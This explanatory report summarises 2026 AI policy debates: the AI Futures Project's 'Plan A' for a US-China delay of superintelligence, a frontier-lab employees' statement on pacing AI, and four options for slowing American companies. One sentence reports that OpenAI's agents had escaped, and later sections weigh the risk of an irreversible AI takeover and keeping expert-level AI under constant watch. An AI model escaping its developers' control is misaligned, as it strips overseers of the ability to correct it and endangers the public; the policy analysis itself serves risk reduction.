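The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, describes a scenario in which governments turn an abrupt takeoff into a gradual one. It presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

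Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, which they keep in guarded data centres where people and other AIs watch it constantly. They use this AI to work on alignment, and build superintelligence only when they are confident that they have solved alignment.

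Even during the "slowdown", output might double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Growth this fast could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage over China in ten years. The plan therefore limits AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

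Plan A depends on dangerous AI needing many chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But AI training has recently become about three times as efficient each year. If a secret project could keep up that rate, its chips could do as much after about four years as all the world's chips can do today. The plan therefore has to slow research on algorithms as well as control hardware.

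Byrnes's scenario would defeat it completely, because his brain-like AI might need only a single graphics card. In the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who was asked about this possibility replied that sudden breakthroughs requiring far less computing power than the leading systems seem to be rare. Recent AI progress makes this a reasonable assumption, but Byrnes rejects it.

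The plan also assumes that several AIs with similar abilities and different goals will exist. A reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* was about 70% confident that the plan would produce such a world. A commenter on the announcement questioned whether politicians would accept the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028, as the scenario requires. Politicians are more likely to accept it if weaker AI alarms people first.

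Delay also carries risks. Alexander notes that arms-control agreements often collapse, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement to delay AI development collapsed after years of restraint, the unused computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff. To address this overhang problem, the AI Futures Project proposes a system of "mutually assured compute destruction".

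### The employees' statement on pacing AI

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, because competition keeps any company or country from doing so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

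Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) and lists 1,224 signatures. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. In an early count, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3%) and 199 at Google and its laboratory DeepMind (2%). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman said on a podcast after the July incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

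The statement assumes that automated research could speed up dangerously and that people will notice in time to use the new tools. METR's findings in November made the first assumption more plausible. The statement does not depend on weaker AI transforming the economy. If an obscure prototype became superintelligent within hours, the option to slow down would help only if somebody had already used it.

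Nate Soares thought the statement understated the danger. He objected to the hope it expressed that extra time would allow better security and oversight, because he doubted that either could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought fewer important people would have signed a stronger version.

Others doubt the need for such tools. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much faster AI's abilities would then improve, and they suggest other policies instead. Winter and Bullock (2026) had already proposed in April, in *Radical Optionality*, that governments avoid overregulation for now and build the capacity to regulate once the need becomes clear. This works well in a gradual takeoff, but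 in an abrupt one the need might become clear too late.

### Four ways to pace American companies

A week after the statement, the AI Futures Project suggested how the US government could pace AI development on its own. It listed four options, starting with the simplest, and recommended using only one of the second and third options.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
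| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could prepare training data for later, and people would still make AI more efficient |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish | It gains most of its extra time before AI becomes very dangerous |
| Older AI only | Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to recognise when a company is using AI for AI research |
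| Limit on risk | Outside experts must judge that a company creates less than a 1% risk of catastrophe each month | The judgements are subjective, and companies or officials could put pressure on the experts |

The rule about older models has more effect the faster AI improves. If AI's usefulness for research doubles every nine months, a nine-month-old model is half as useful as the newest one. If it doubles every three months, the older model is only an eighth as useful. People who expect a gradual takeoff can therefore accept the rule without giving up much. However, the rule would not prevent a jump that human researchers and older AI could produce on their own.

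To illustrate the limit on risk, the AI Futures Project supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. It also supposes that this pace would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation could reduce to 40%. If three companies each create a 1% risk every month, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the same total. A monthly limit must therefore be stricter when takeoff is slower if total risk is to stay the same.

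How long the United States can slow down alone depends on its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. A year would be very valuable in an 18-month takeoff, but much less so in one lasting a decade. Slowing down could even increase the lead if companies used the time to prevent theft. Christiano gave the same reason for wanting them to pause work on better algorithms.

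The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin by the time AI can fully automate programming. Its members disagree about whether to start sooner. Early limits would mostly add time before that point and less time afterwards, when more capable AI could help with safety research. But a government that waits might change its mind, or reach agreement only after AI has passed more dangerous milestones. Some members think strict limits would already be clearly beneficial, while others expect them to make little difference or help slightly. They all want the government to start testing moderate limits now, so that it knows how to enforce stricter ones later.
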